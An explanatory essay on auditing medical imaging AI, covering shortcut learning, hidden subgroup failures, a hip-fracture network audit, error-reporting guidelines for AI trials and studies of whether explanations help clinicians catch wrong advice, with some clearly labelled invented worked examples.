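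*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for finding where a system fails. It defines an algorithmic error as any inaccurate output. It also counts a correct output as an error if the system clearly reached it by a flawed route, because the same route is likely to lead to a wrong answer later. A failure mode is a condition under which the system errs repeatedly. For example, a single missed hip fracture is an error, but repeatedly missing fractures in people with deformed hips is a failure mode, which a hospital can plan for.

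### Hidden stratification

A good average result can hide poor performance in a subgroup of the data that nobody has labelled. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for the presence of unlabelled subgroups.

Their most worrying example concerns pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a network developed on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether the patient had a drain. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall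 figure mostly reflected performance on patients with a drain, who made up 80% of the cases. These patients needed the software least because they were already being treated, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

Suppose a hospital tests a similar network on 1,000 pneumothoraces, 800 with a drain and 200 without. If the network finds 95% of the first group and 55% of the second, it finds 760 plus 110, or 870, for an overall sensitivity of 87%. The hospital will not learn that the network misses almost half of the untreated cases unless someone records which patients had drains.

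A misleading object in the image is one reason a system can do badly on a subgroup. It can also do badly if the subgroup is rare, if its signs are faint or if its training labels are often wrong. In the same paper, a network found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

### How a system's errors differ from a clinician's

Doctors have long experience of each other's mistakes. According to Liu and colleagues, 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception. The radiologist misses an abnormality because it is faint, because she does not search the whole image, or because she stops looking after finding another one. A department can guard against these errors, for example by having a second radiologist read difficult images.

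Software processes the whole image every time, and finding one abnormality does not make it less likely to find another. It generally works well on cases that resemble its training data, but its output becomes less predictable the more a new case differs from them. Medical images vary in so many ways that developers often cannot say which patients differ greatly from those in the training data. A difference too small for a doctor to notice can cause a serious error, and software lacks the medical knowledge to recognize an absurd answer.

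A doctor and a program that miss different fractures will together miss fewer than either would alone, provided the doctor examines every X-ray as carefully as before. But the program may fail on an X-ray that looks easy to her, so if she saves her attention for the ones that look difficult, both may miss the same fracture.

### Three cases of shortcut learning

Many of these failures come from shortcuts. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) describes a shortcut as a spurious correlation between a diagnosis and something in the image that is not part of the disease, such as a chest drain or the patient's position. A network that relies on a shortcut does well in tests as long as the test images have the same correlation.

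Surgical ink is a simple example. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested how purple skin markings affected a network already approved as a medical device in Europe. They used three sets of images, each showing 130 moles and melanomas. The markings raised the network's melanoma scores, so it called more harmless moles cancerous (Healio, *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training*, 2019). Doctors tend to mark the moles that worry them, so the ink had probably appeared more often beside melanomas in the training images.

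A shortcut can also be spread across the whole image. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed signs of pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the same two institutions but 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

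The AUC of 0.931 was misleading even for the two original hospitals. It was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In roughly three out of four such pairs, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, so a network could rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but the hospital could also be identified from most other parts.

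Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the shortcut. They put together groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. When 5% of patients at both hospitals had pneumonia, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When they chose patients so that the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at those two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. A developer who tested only on the original hospitals would have preferred the network that did worse in Indiana.

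In the third case, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) used explanation methods to examine networks that other researchers had reported to be accurate at detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. It found that the networks relied on confounding factors instead of signs of the disease. Liu and colleagues say that the markers showing left and right, and the position of the patient's shoulders, could mislead such a model.

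Testing at a new hospital exposed the shortcut in the pneumonia network, but Zech and colleagues point out that some shortcuts reflect ordinary medical practice and may exist everywhere, so this kind of testing would not expose them all. Doctors treat pneumothorax with drains in both Indiana and New York, so a network that relies on drains to detect it could pass tests in both places and still miss untreated patients. This weakens the case for relying on validation that reports only overall accuracy, even across many hospitals.

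### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues adapted their five-step audit from Raji and colleagues' general framework for auditing AI. They demonstrate the audit on a program that detects hip fractures.

The first step is scoping, in which the auditors write down what the system is for and how it should change patients' care. The hip program was meant to find fractures on X-rays so that patients could be admitted and operated on sooner, with fewer unnecessary scans. The auditors also list outcomes so serious that they should never happen. They check whether the hospital uses the system as the developer intended, because a mismatch can lead to many more errors. *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images* reports that when researchers gave ordinary close-up photographs to a network trained on magnified images of the skin, the share of lesions it classified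 correctly fell from 79.7% to 68.9%, but the share of dangerous lesions it missed rose from 11.8% to 39.5%.

The auditors next map how data reach the system, what staff do with its output and which existing checks might catch a mistake. They then carry out a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from engineering. For each step, they write down what could go wrong, what might cause it and what it would do to the patient. They score each failure for its severity, its likely frequency and how likely staff are to detect it before it does harm. They then combine the scores into a risk priority number.

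The hip-fracture auditors scored the severity and occurrence of failures from 1 to 4, where a severity of 4 meant possible injury or death and an occurrence of 4 meant several times a day. They did not score detection because staff could not easily have detected most of the failures. Suppose they had given a missed fracture a severity of 4 and an occurrence of 2, and a false alarm a severity of 2 and an occurrence of 3. Multiplying the scores gives 8 for the missed fracture and 6 for the false alarm, so they would investigate missed fractures first. Liu and colleagues stress that the scores are subjective and that the product only ranks the risks, so even a low product does not show that a system is safe.

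In the third step, the auditors collect documents and data. They need earlier test results, a description of the training data, a diagram of how the software processes each image, and details of the model and its version. The training images are less useful, because a deep network can make almost no mistakes on those and still do badly on new patients. The auditors also need cases with known answers. These can be hard to get once a system is in use, since a hospital may never learn that a patient it sent home had a fracture.

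The fourth step, testing, has three parts. In exploratory error analysis, the auditors compare every false positive and false negative with cases the system got right, and try to find what the errors have in common. The radiologist who noticed the missing chest drains was doing this.

In subgroup testing, auditors measure performance separately for different kinds of patient. Age and sex are usually on record, but a specialist often has to label medically important groups, such as patients with subtle fractures, by hand. This takes time, so auditors can use the risk priority numbers to choose which groups to label. They will still miss any group they do not think of. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that important failure modes do not always match the information developers have about their images.

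Software that sorts images into clusters can help show where a system fails. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on the pneumothorax cases, 17% of the images in the cluster with the most errors showed drains, compared with 84% in the cluster with the fewest. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, however, the clusters did not separate the groups the researchers already knew about. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a more basic problem with clustering, which usually relies on the network's own internal representation of the images. Developers train networks to ignore irrelevant variation, so a difference in how two hospitals take X-rays might cause errors without showing up in the clusters.

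In the third kind of test, adversarial testing, auditors look for the worst the system can do. They alter an input and see how the output changes, or they test the system on unusually difficult cases. For example, they could move the left–right marker on an X-ray and check whether the diagnosis changes.

In the last step, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the system's purpose and decide whether the hospital should keep using the system, use it differently or stop. They should also report errors that other staff caught in time, because another hospital may not have the same safeguard.

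### What a hospital can do without the developer

A hospital can do most of this testing on a secret model if the developer lets it submit cases and see the outputs. It can review errors and compare subgroups using its own patients. Liu and colleagues think such testing gives most of the benefit of access to the code. But only the developer knows what was in the training data, unless it publishes a description.

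Developers and hospitals differ more in how they can fix a problem. A developer can retrain the model with more examples of the cases it gets wrong, change the operating point or narrow the system's intended use, although large changes may need a regulator's approval. A hospital usually cannot change the model, but it can require a radiologist to check certain outputs, standardise where technicians put the left–right marker, or agree in advance on a minimum performance below which it will switch the system off. Before switching it off, the hospital may have to consider the harm of suddenly withdrawing a tool that staff depend on.

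A hospital can also choose not to use the software on certain patients, but only if staff can identify them beforehand. A technician can see that a patient has a metal hip, but staff can't exclude patients with subtle fractures because finding those fractures is the software's job. Liu and colleagues add that excluding a group could leave its members with worse care than other patients.

### The hip-fracture audit

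Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues report the results of the hip-fracture audit in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022). They trained their network on 45,786 hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, 4,861 of which showed a fracture. They then gave the network and five radiologists 400 other X-rays from the hospital's emergency department, half of which showed a fracture. The radiologists had no information about the patients' symptoms.

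The network's AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for the radiologists. With its operating point set at a score of 0.62, the network missed 9 of the 200 fractures and raised one false alarm, for a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 99.5%. No radiologist matched it on either measure. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the radiologists, because it counted a fracture as found only if they were definite about it. When the researchers also counted answers such as "likely fracture, needs further imaging", the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985.

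Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested the network on 81 X-rays from Stanford in California. Although the AUC was 0.980, the network missed 10 of the 40 fractures at the operating point of 0.62, a sensitivity of only 75.0%. The researchers judged that this would make it clinically unusable there. To get sensitivity back above 95%, they had to lower the operating point to 0.0001, which gave a sensitivity of 97.4% and a specificity of 87.8%. They chose this value using the same 81 X-rays, so it might work less well on new patients.

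The network still ranked the Stanford patients well, but its scores had shifted. A doctor would reasonably have taken a score of 0.01 to mean that the hip was intact, but at Stanford that score was well above the threshold for a second look.

The subgroup tests in the Adelaide study found few weaknesses in the network. It did slightly worse in patients over 80, but so did the radiologists. Among the groups the researchers had defined in advance, the radiologists did better than the network only on subtle fractures, with an AUC of 0.982 against 0.964, and there were only nine such fractures. The researchers had no data on race or ethnicity, so they could not test for differences there.

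A radiologist who reviewed the network's ten errors noticed that several involved abnormal bones. The team then went back through all 400 X-rays and found six with either severe deformity of the top of the thigh bone or Paget's disease, which disrupts the bone's normal structure. The network was wrong on three of these six, an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% across all 400. The six made up 1.5% of the X-rays but 30% of the errors.

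Another error was a fracture whose broken ends had clearly moved apart, which a doctor would be unlikely to miss. This error was not apparent from the subgroup figures, because the network's AUC for moderately and severely displaced fractures was 1.000. An AUC that high means only that these fractures scored above nearly all the healthy hips, so one of them can still score below 0.62.

### Whether six cases prove anything

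One objection is that six cases are too few to show anything. With three errors in six, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The team also defined the group after seeing the errors, and anyone who studies ten mistakes long enough is likely to find something that some of them share.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reply that the audit was meant to discover possible problems, not to demonstrate a statistically robust effect. This is a good answer as long as nobody concludes from the audit that the network fails on half of all abnormal hips. The audit does give the team a specific suspicion that would be easy to check. In 20 more X-rays of abnormal hips, an error rate of 2.5% would produce about one error at most, while a rate of 50% would produce about ten. The team proposed monitoring these cases and excluding deformed hips from the program's intended use if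 the problem was confirmed. In the meantime, a hospital could have a radiologist read these X-rays first with little extra work.

Small numbers are a bigger problem when an audit finds nothing. If a bone disease affects one patient in 1,000, a set of 400 X-rays will probably not include anyone who has it. Ten errors can reveal a failure mode, but if they show no pattern, the system may still fail in ways the audit missed.

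### Right answers reached by the wrong route

A network that detects a pneumothorax from the chest drain used to treat it gives the right answer, so the case never appears on a list of errors. Liu and colleagues would still count it as an algorithmic error, but an auditor can recognise it only with some evidence of how the network reached its answer. Error analysis therefore cannot fully replace interpretability. In an additive model, the auditor could look for a term that raises the predicted probability of pneumothorax when a drain is present. With a deep network, she has to rely on heat maps or tests with altered images.

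The hip-fracture team's Grad-CAM heat maps tended to highlight the inner edge of the top of the thigh bone, which forms part of a smooth curve that radiologists also check. The maps often left out the outer edge, even when the fracture was visible there and the network had correctly reported it. This may explain why the network missed the displaced fracture, since the broken pieces happened to line up so that the inner curve looked intact. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that heat maps have known failings and that little can be learned from one error. The explanation is a guess, but other auditors could test it by collecting more fractures of this kind.

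Auditors can learn something about how a network reaches its predictions without looking inside it. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues trained a different hip-fracture network at Mount Sinai, which had an AUC of 0.78. They then tested it on X-rays of fractured hips matched with X-rays of unbroken hips. The matched patients were similar in age, symptoms and other respects, and their X-rays had been taken in similar circumstances, including the type of scanner. On this matched set the AUC was 0.52, no better than chance. The network had been predicting fractures almost entirely from who the patients were and how the hospital had handled them.

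A radiologist who combined that network's output with the patient's age and symptoms would have counted much of the same evidence twice. Badgeley and colleagues ran a similar test on the Adelaide network, though with fewer variables to match on, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. This is good evidence that the network was detecting fractures.

Matching works only for variables that somebody has recorded and thought to include. In the 1990s pneumonia project, it could have caught the asthma pattern, which the researchers knew about, but not the chest pain pattern, which nobody had suspected. Matching can also show that a network relies on a shortcut across a group of patients, but not whether it did so for a particular patient.

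## Reporting error analyses in publications

The hip-fracture team published its network's errors, so a hospital considering that program would know to have someone check X-rays of deformed hips. A hospital that lacks the staff or past cases to run its own audit depends on developers and researchers to publish the errors they find. Reporting guidelines for medical research have called for this since 2020.

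### What the guidelines ask for

CONSORT is a checklist of what to include in a report of a randomised trial, and many medical journals endorse it. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, extended it to create CONSORT-AI, adding 14 items for trials of AI. Under item 19, researchers should describe the results of any analysis of "performance errors" and how they identified the errors, or explain why they did no such analysis.

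A performance error is any instance in which the AI fails to perform as expected, such as a wrong prediction, a small drop in accuracy or a failure to give any output. CONSORT-AI leaves researchers to specify what counts in their own trial, so two trials of the same program can report different error rates because the researchers counted different things. The definition doesn't mention correct answers reached by flawed reasoning, which the medical algorithmic audit would treat as errors.

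A trial can comply with item 19 without studying any errors. Its report can simply include a sentence such as "We did not analyse errors because the trial was too small." This is still useful, because readers learn that no analysis was done.

Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues add, in their explanation of the item, that researchers should discuss what the errors imply and set out ways to reduce the risk, so that readers can judge when, and for which patients, the system is safe to use. They also encourage researchers to compare error rates between groups of patients, though the item does not require it.

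A companion checklist, SPIRIT-AI, applies to trial protocols, which researchers write before a trial begins. Researchers following it should specify any plans to identify and analyse performance errors, or explain why they have none. A plan made in advance helps readers distinguish a weakness the researchers set out to test from a pattern they noticed afterwards.

Under the DECIDE-AI guideline, early, small-scale studies in which clinicians use a system on real patients should report significant errors and malfunctions, how often they happened and their apparent causes. STARD-AI is the guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy, and TRIPOD+AI is the one for studies that develop or validate prediction models. These two kinds of study usually report a sensitivity or an AUC, which reflects how often the system was wrong but not which patients it was wrong about.

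Under TRIPOD-LLM, studies of language models should report the model's name, its version and the last date of its training, among other things (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*). Without those details, readers can't tell whether a published error came from the model their hospital uses.

### How often trials comply

Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, checked 65 trials published in the two years after CONSORT-AI appeared. The median trial met 90% of the full checklist, but 37 of the 51 items come from the original CONSORT, and some of the others are easy to meet. For example, every trial stated what the AI was for. Fewer trials, 77%, met the item on error analysis.

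Two later reviews found much lower rates. In *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, Zhong, Zhu and Huang (2025) found that 2 of 19 trials met the item. Ko and colleagues found that 27 of 74 reports on generative AI, nearly all of them about language models, met it in full.

| Review | Reports | Met the error item | How the reviewers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
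| Martindale and colleagues | 65, AI in all areas of health care | 77% | Every part of the item met, or item judged not applicable |
| Zhong and colleagues | 19, AI in primary care | 11% | Yes or no |
| Ko and colleagues | 74, generative AI | 36.5% | Every sub-question met |

These rates are not directly comparable because Ko and colleagues split the item into sub-questions. They asked whether each report described cases of error, explained how the researchers had identified them, discussed the implications and set out ways to reduce the risk. If a report had no error analysis, they asked whether it gave a reason. A report that described errors carefully but did not set out ways to reduce the risk would count as only partly compliant.

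Suppose 100 trials fall into these groups:

- 30 describe their errors, how they found them, what they imply and how to reduce the risk.
- 20 describe their errors and how they found them, but nothing more.
- 10 explain why they did no analysis.
- 15 say nothing about errors, but test a kind of AI for which errors are hard to define.
- 25 say nothing, although errors would have been easy to define.

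A reviewer would report 75% compliance by following only the item's wording and passing trials to which it does not seem to apply, but 40% by requiring every sub-question to be addressed and applying the item to all trials. Fifty of the trials analysed their errors, which neither percentage measures.

Martindale and colleagues gave a figure of 77% but also wrote that relatively few trials had reported the results of an error analysis, and that exploring errors was still not standard practice. The way they treated inapplicable items probably explains this discrepancy. They had particular trouble with programs that deliver therapy or counselling, because it was hard to say what would count as an error unless the reply was obvious nonsense. Ko and colleagues suggest that a future version of CONSORT-AI should name the types of error specific to generative AI. For a program that summarises medical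 notes, these might include an invented drug dose or an omitted allergy.

The reviews also covered different trials. Martindale and colleagues left out papers submitted before CONSORT-AI existed, whereas Zhong and colleagues included papers from any year. The rate in primary care is based on only 19 trials, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 33%. The three figures therefore cannot show whether reporting has improved or worsened since 2020.

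A trial protocol can score well overall on SPIRIT-AI and still not cover errors. The 21 primary care protocols that Zhong and colleagues examined met 68% of the SPIRIT-AI items, but only 5 (24%) met the item on errors. *Concordance with SPIRIT-AI guidelines in reporting of randomized controlled trial protocols* reports a median of 78% for cancer trials, but those protocols may still have covered errors poorly.

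It is also unclear whether following the guideline leads researchers to report errors. In the review by Ko and colleagues, the nine reports that cited CONSORT-AI gave more information than the others about access to the AI and how people had used it, but did not differ significantly on the error item. Nine reports are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Most researchers may also have had little prompting to follow the guideline, since only 3 of the 52 journals in the review by Martindale and colleagues required or recommended it.

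Researchers who report a system's errors may not report whether clinicians caught them, which is what a clinician most needs to know. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a 2026 review, found that 3 of its 11 studies reported errors or malfunctions, mainly incidental problems such as poor images and software glitches. None of the studies reported how often clinicians had agreed with the system or overridden it, so a reader could not tell whether they had caught its mistakes.

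A larger review could fill this gap. In *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Kale, Hogg and colleagues (2024) set out a plan to collect the errors and patient harms reported in randomised trials of AI. They also planned to compare wrong outputs with wrong actions, for example by checking whether a patient received a drug that a program had wrongly recommended. They had identified 423 papers to read in full and expected to finish the analysis and write-up by July 2024, but the results do not appear to have been published.

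AI researchers are not unusual in reporting harm poorly. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a review that found no information on severe adverse events in 27% of 133 trial reports published in leading general medical journals in 2006 and 2007. Hospitals still lack the information they need, even if the problem extends beyond AI.

### What the FDA's public summaries contain

Many devices have no published trial, so a hospital may turn to the summary that the FDA publishes when it clears a device. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the summaries of 691 AI devices cleared between 1995 and July 2023. Of the summaries, 71.8% gave no results from a safety assessment, and only 4.2% mentioned algorithmic errors as a risk. Few reported basic accuracy figures such as sensitivity (24.0%) or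 specificity (22.0%).

The remaining 28.2% did not necessarily include an error analysis. Some of the safety assessments Lin and colleagues describe included tests of electrical safety or of whether a material was safe on skin. These tests matter for a heart monitor worn on the body, but they cannot show which patients' heart rhythms the software misreads. Similarly, a summary may list "false negatives" as a risk, which is true of almost any diagnostic test, without reporting how often the device misses disease or in which patients.

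A summary may also omit work that the manufacturer did and showed to the FDA, so these figures measure what the public can read, not how well companies tested their devices. The share of summaries that reported a safety assessment fell from 36.8% for devices cleared before 2021 to 13.4% for later ones, while the share that reported performance separately for groups such as men and women rose from 2.5% to 19.3%.

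### An example of a usable error report

Suppose researchers test a program that looks for broken wrists on X-rays by randomly assigning patients in an emergency department to a doctor who uses the program or one who works without it. A paper that reported only the program's sensitivity of 92% and specificity of 95% would make it sound safe. A usable error report would also include the kinds of details in this table, which are invented for this example.

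| Detail | What the report says |
|---|---|
| Version and denominator | Version 3.2 read 2,000 X-rays, 400 of which showed a fracture. |
| How the researchers found errors | Two radiologists who had not seen the program's output reviewed every X-ray. |
| Types of error | The program missed 32 fractures and raised 80 false alarms. |
| Subgroup | It missed 14 of 40 growth-plate fractures in children and 18 of 360 other fractures. The researchers noticed this after the trial. |
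| Severity | Five of the 32 missed fractures needed an operation. |
| Whether clinicians caught the errors | Doctors acted on every correct alert and noticed 23 of the 32 missed fractures. Of the 9 they overlooked, 6 were growth-plate fractures. |
| Mitigation | A radiologist will read all children's wrist X-rays before the child goes home. |

A growth plate is the area of cartilage where a child's bone is still growing. The program missed 35% of fractures there, compared with 5% of other fractures. With only 40 growth plate fractures, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 52%, but even 21% is far above 5%.

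The report should also include results for the doctors without the program. Suppose they saw the same mix of patients and overlooked 14 of 400 fractures, including 2 of 40 growth-plate fractures. Doctors with the program overlooked only 9 fractures in total, so the program seems to have helped overall. But they overlooked 6 growth-plate fractures rather than 2, perhaps because the lack of an alert reassured them. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it does not prove that the program harms children, but it is a good reason for a hospital to take precautions and for other researchers to study the same group.

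### Who benefits from a published list of errors

A clinician who reads an error analysis can judge whether her patients resemble those whose cases the program got wrong. A clinic that treats only adults can largely disregard errors involving growth plates, whereas a children's hospital might decide not to buy the program. Neither could have made that judgment from the overall sensitivity of 92% alone.

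A hospital that treats adults and children could use the program only for adults, or it could have a radiologist read every child's X-ray. The report helps the hospital estimate how much radiologist time those readings would take and how many missed fractures they might prevent.

Researchers can also combine errors from several studies. The hip-fracture network made three errors on six abnormal hips, which left its true error rate for such hips very uncertain. If four more hospitals each tested it on six abnormal hips and found three errors, the total would be 15 in 30, and the plausible range would narrow to about 31% to 69%.

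For their results to be combined, the studies need to define the group in the same way, test the same version of the network and report the result even if the network made no errors. If only hospitals that found a problem published their figures, the combined error rate would be too high. Each study therefore has to report how many abnormal hips it tested and how many the network got wrong.

### Objections to publishing errors

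Critics could object that most trials are too small to reveal much about errors. Ko and colleagues reviewed trials with a median of 100 participants. In a typical trial of that size, 50 people would use the AI. If it makes a dangerous error for one person in 100, there is a roughly 60% chance that none of the 50 will experience it.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* accepts that randomised trials cannot detect differences in rare harms between groups, but still asks researchers to report all the harms they observe. Reporting all observed errors makes sense too, as it did for the six abnormal hips. Researchers can avoid overstating a rare error by giving the raw numbers and saying whether they had planned to examine the group in which it occurred.

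Software also changes after publication. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of the radiology AI devices studied had received software updates. An update can remove old errors and introduce new ones, as the Transpara update did in breast screening. A hospital relying on an old list of errors might keep a precaution it no longer needs and miss a new problem.

A list of old errors can still help a hospital test the new version. If the researchers kept the 14 X-rays on which the wrist program missed a growth-plate fracture, the developer could run version 3.3 on them. If it still missed 12 of the fractures, the hospital would know to keep its precaution. If it found all 14, the hospital would need to test it on other children before dropping the precaution, because the developer might have trained the new version on those X-rays.

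None of this is possible unless a paper states which version of the system it tested, and many papers do not. Martindale and colleagues found that only 20% of trials met the reporting item on version, and Ko and colleagues found that 23.0% met it in full. The problem is worse for commercial chatbots, which companies often update without a public record of the changes. Ko and colleagues note that "GPT-4" has referred to several versions that perform differently. A company may also withdraw a version, and then nobody can rerun the cases that version got wrong.

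Companies have a commercial reason to withhold their programs' errors. If one manufacturer publishes 32 missed fractures and its competitor publishes nothing, a buyer may choose the competitor, whose program could be worse. A voluntary system can therefore penalise the most open manufacturer, which is a good argument for requiring all of them to publish their errors. Keeping the model itself secret is a weaker excuse for not publishing, because the wrist report contains no code, weights or training data.

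A short list of errors can also give false reassurance, because it might only mean that nobody looked hard for them. In trials of software that helps doctors find growths during a colonoscopy, for example, doctors remove the growths they find and send them to a laboratory. The laboratory results can show that a growth was harmless, but they can't reveal a growth that both the doctor and the software overlooked. A report could then list many false alarms and hardly any misses only because the trial had no way of finding the misses.

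Researchers who follow Item 19 report how they identified errors, which partly guards against this. Readers of the wrist trial know that two radiologists checked every X-ray, including those on which neither the program nor the doctor had seen a fracture. The number of patients in each group also matters. If the program had made no errors on 30 patients with metal plates in their wrists, its true error rate for such patients could still be as high as about 10%.

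## Whether explanations help clinicians catch the system's mistakes

In the invented wrist trial, doctors noticed 23 of the 32 fractures that the program had missed. Regulators have hoped that clinicians would catch more mistakes if the system explained its output. The FDA, for example, has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Researchers can test this by giving clinicians wrong advice, with and without an explanation, and counting how often the clinicians correct it.

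### Joint accuracy and uncorrected errors

Suppose a system gives the right advice in 900 of 1,000 cases. Clinicians accept 95% of its right advice and correct 40% of its wrong advice. The hospital then adds explanations that make both right and wrong advice more convincing. Clinicians now accept 98% of the right advice but correct only 20% of the wrong advice.

| Of 1,000 cases | Without explanations | With explanations |
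|---|---|---|
| Right advice, accepted | 855 | 882 |
| Right advice, rejected | 45 | 18 |
| Wrong advice, corrected | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong advice, not corrected | 60 | 80 |
| Right final decisions | 895 | 902 |

With explanations, the system's uncorrected errors rise from 6% to 8% of all cases, so the clinicians have become worse at the task the explanations were supposed to help with. Joint accuracy, the share of cases in which the clinician and the system together reach the right decision, still rises from 89.5% to 90.2%. A study that reported only joint accuracy would make the explanations look helpful. The average hides the increase in uncorrected errors because right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice.

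The explanations lead clinicians to reject correct advice 27 fewer times but to accept 20 more of the system's errors. They do more harm than good if accepting an error does, on average, more than 1.35 times as much harm as rejecting correct advice.

With these acceptance and correction rates, explanations raise joint accuracy only if the system is right in more than about 87% of cases. At a hospital where it is right in 80% of cases, explanations lower joint accuracy from 84.0% to 82.4%. Among patients for whom it is wrong half the time, as the hip-fracture network was on the six abnormal hips, explanations lower joint accuracy from 67.5% to 59.0%.

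An experiment that uses only correct advice can't show whether explanations help clinicians catch the system's mistakes, because clinicians will do better if the explanations simply persuade them to agree. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in the study was correct, which the paper lists as a limitation.

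### How much wrong advice affects clinicians

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, measured the effect of wrong advice given without an explanation. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed the suggested ratings they saw came from a new AI system, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

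*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the system's suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

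The size of the effect in practice is uncertain. The higher figures come from mammograms with correct suggestions, which may have helped the radiologists do better than they would have alone, so the gap may overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. Sánchez also points out that the system was wrong far more often than those in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. It is unclear which way the high error rate affects the result. Radiologists might become suspicious if they see many wrong suggestions, and might stop looking for them if they see only one a month.

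A system can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. With the AI, they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. A heat map over a suspicious area could not have helped, because the system had not marked anything for it to explain.

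Clinicians may respond to bad advice from people much as they do to bad advice from AI. When Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians wrong advice, the physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount whether they were told it came from an AI system or a human expert. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as evidence that clinicians may express scepticism about AI advice and still rely on it. A survey in which doctors say they would question a system is therefore weak evidence that they will.

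### Experiments that added explanations

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps could reduce the effect of wrong advice. The study recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They reviewed cases of acute respiratory failure, including the patients' symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause.

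Each clinician judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
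|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, but the data are compatible with heat maps undoing more than half of it, though very probably not all.

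One of the biased models had learned to estimate a patient's age, and the researchers presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. It gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted bone, which becomes less dense with age, instead of the lungs. This was a true and important clue to the model's flaw, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. A more faithful explanation would not have solved this problem, because the clinicians needed to realise what the highlighted bones meant and then discount the prediction.

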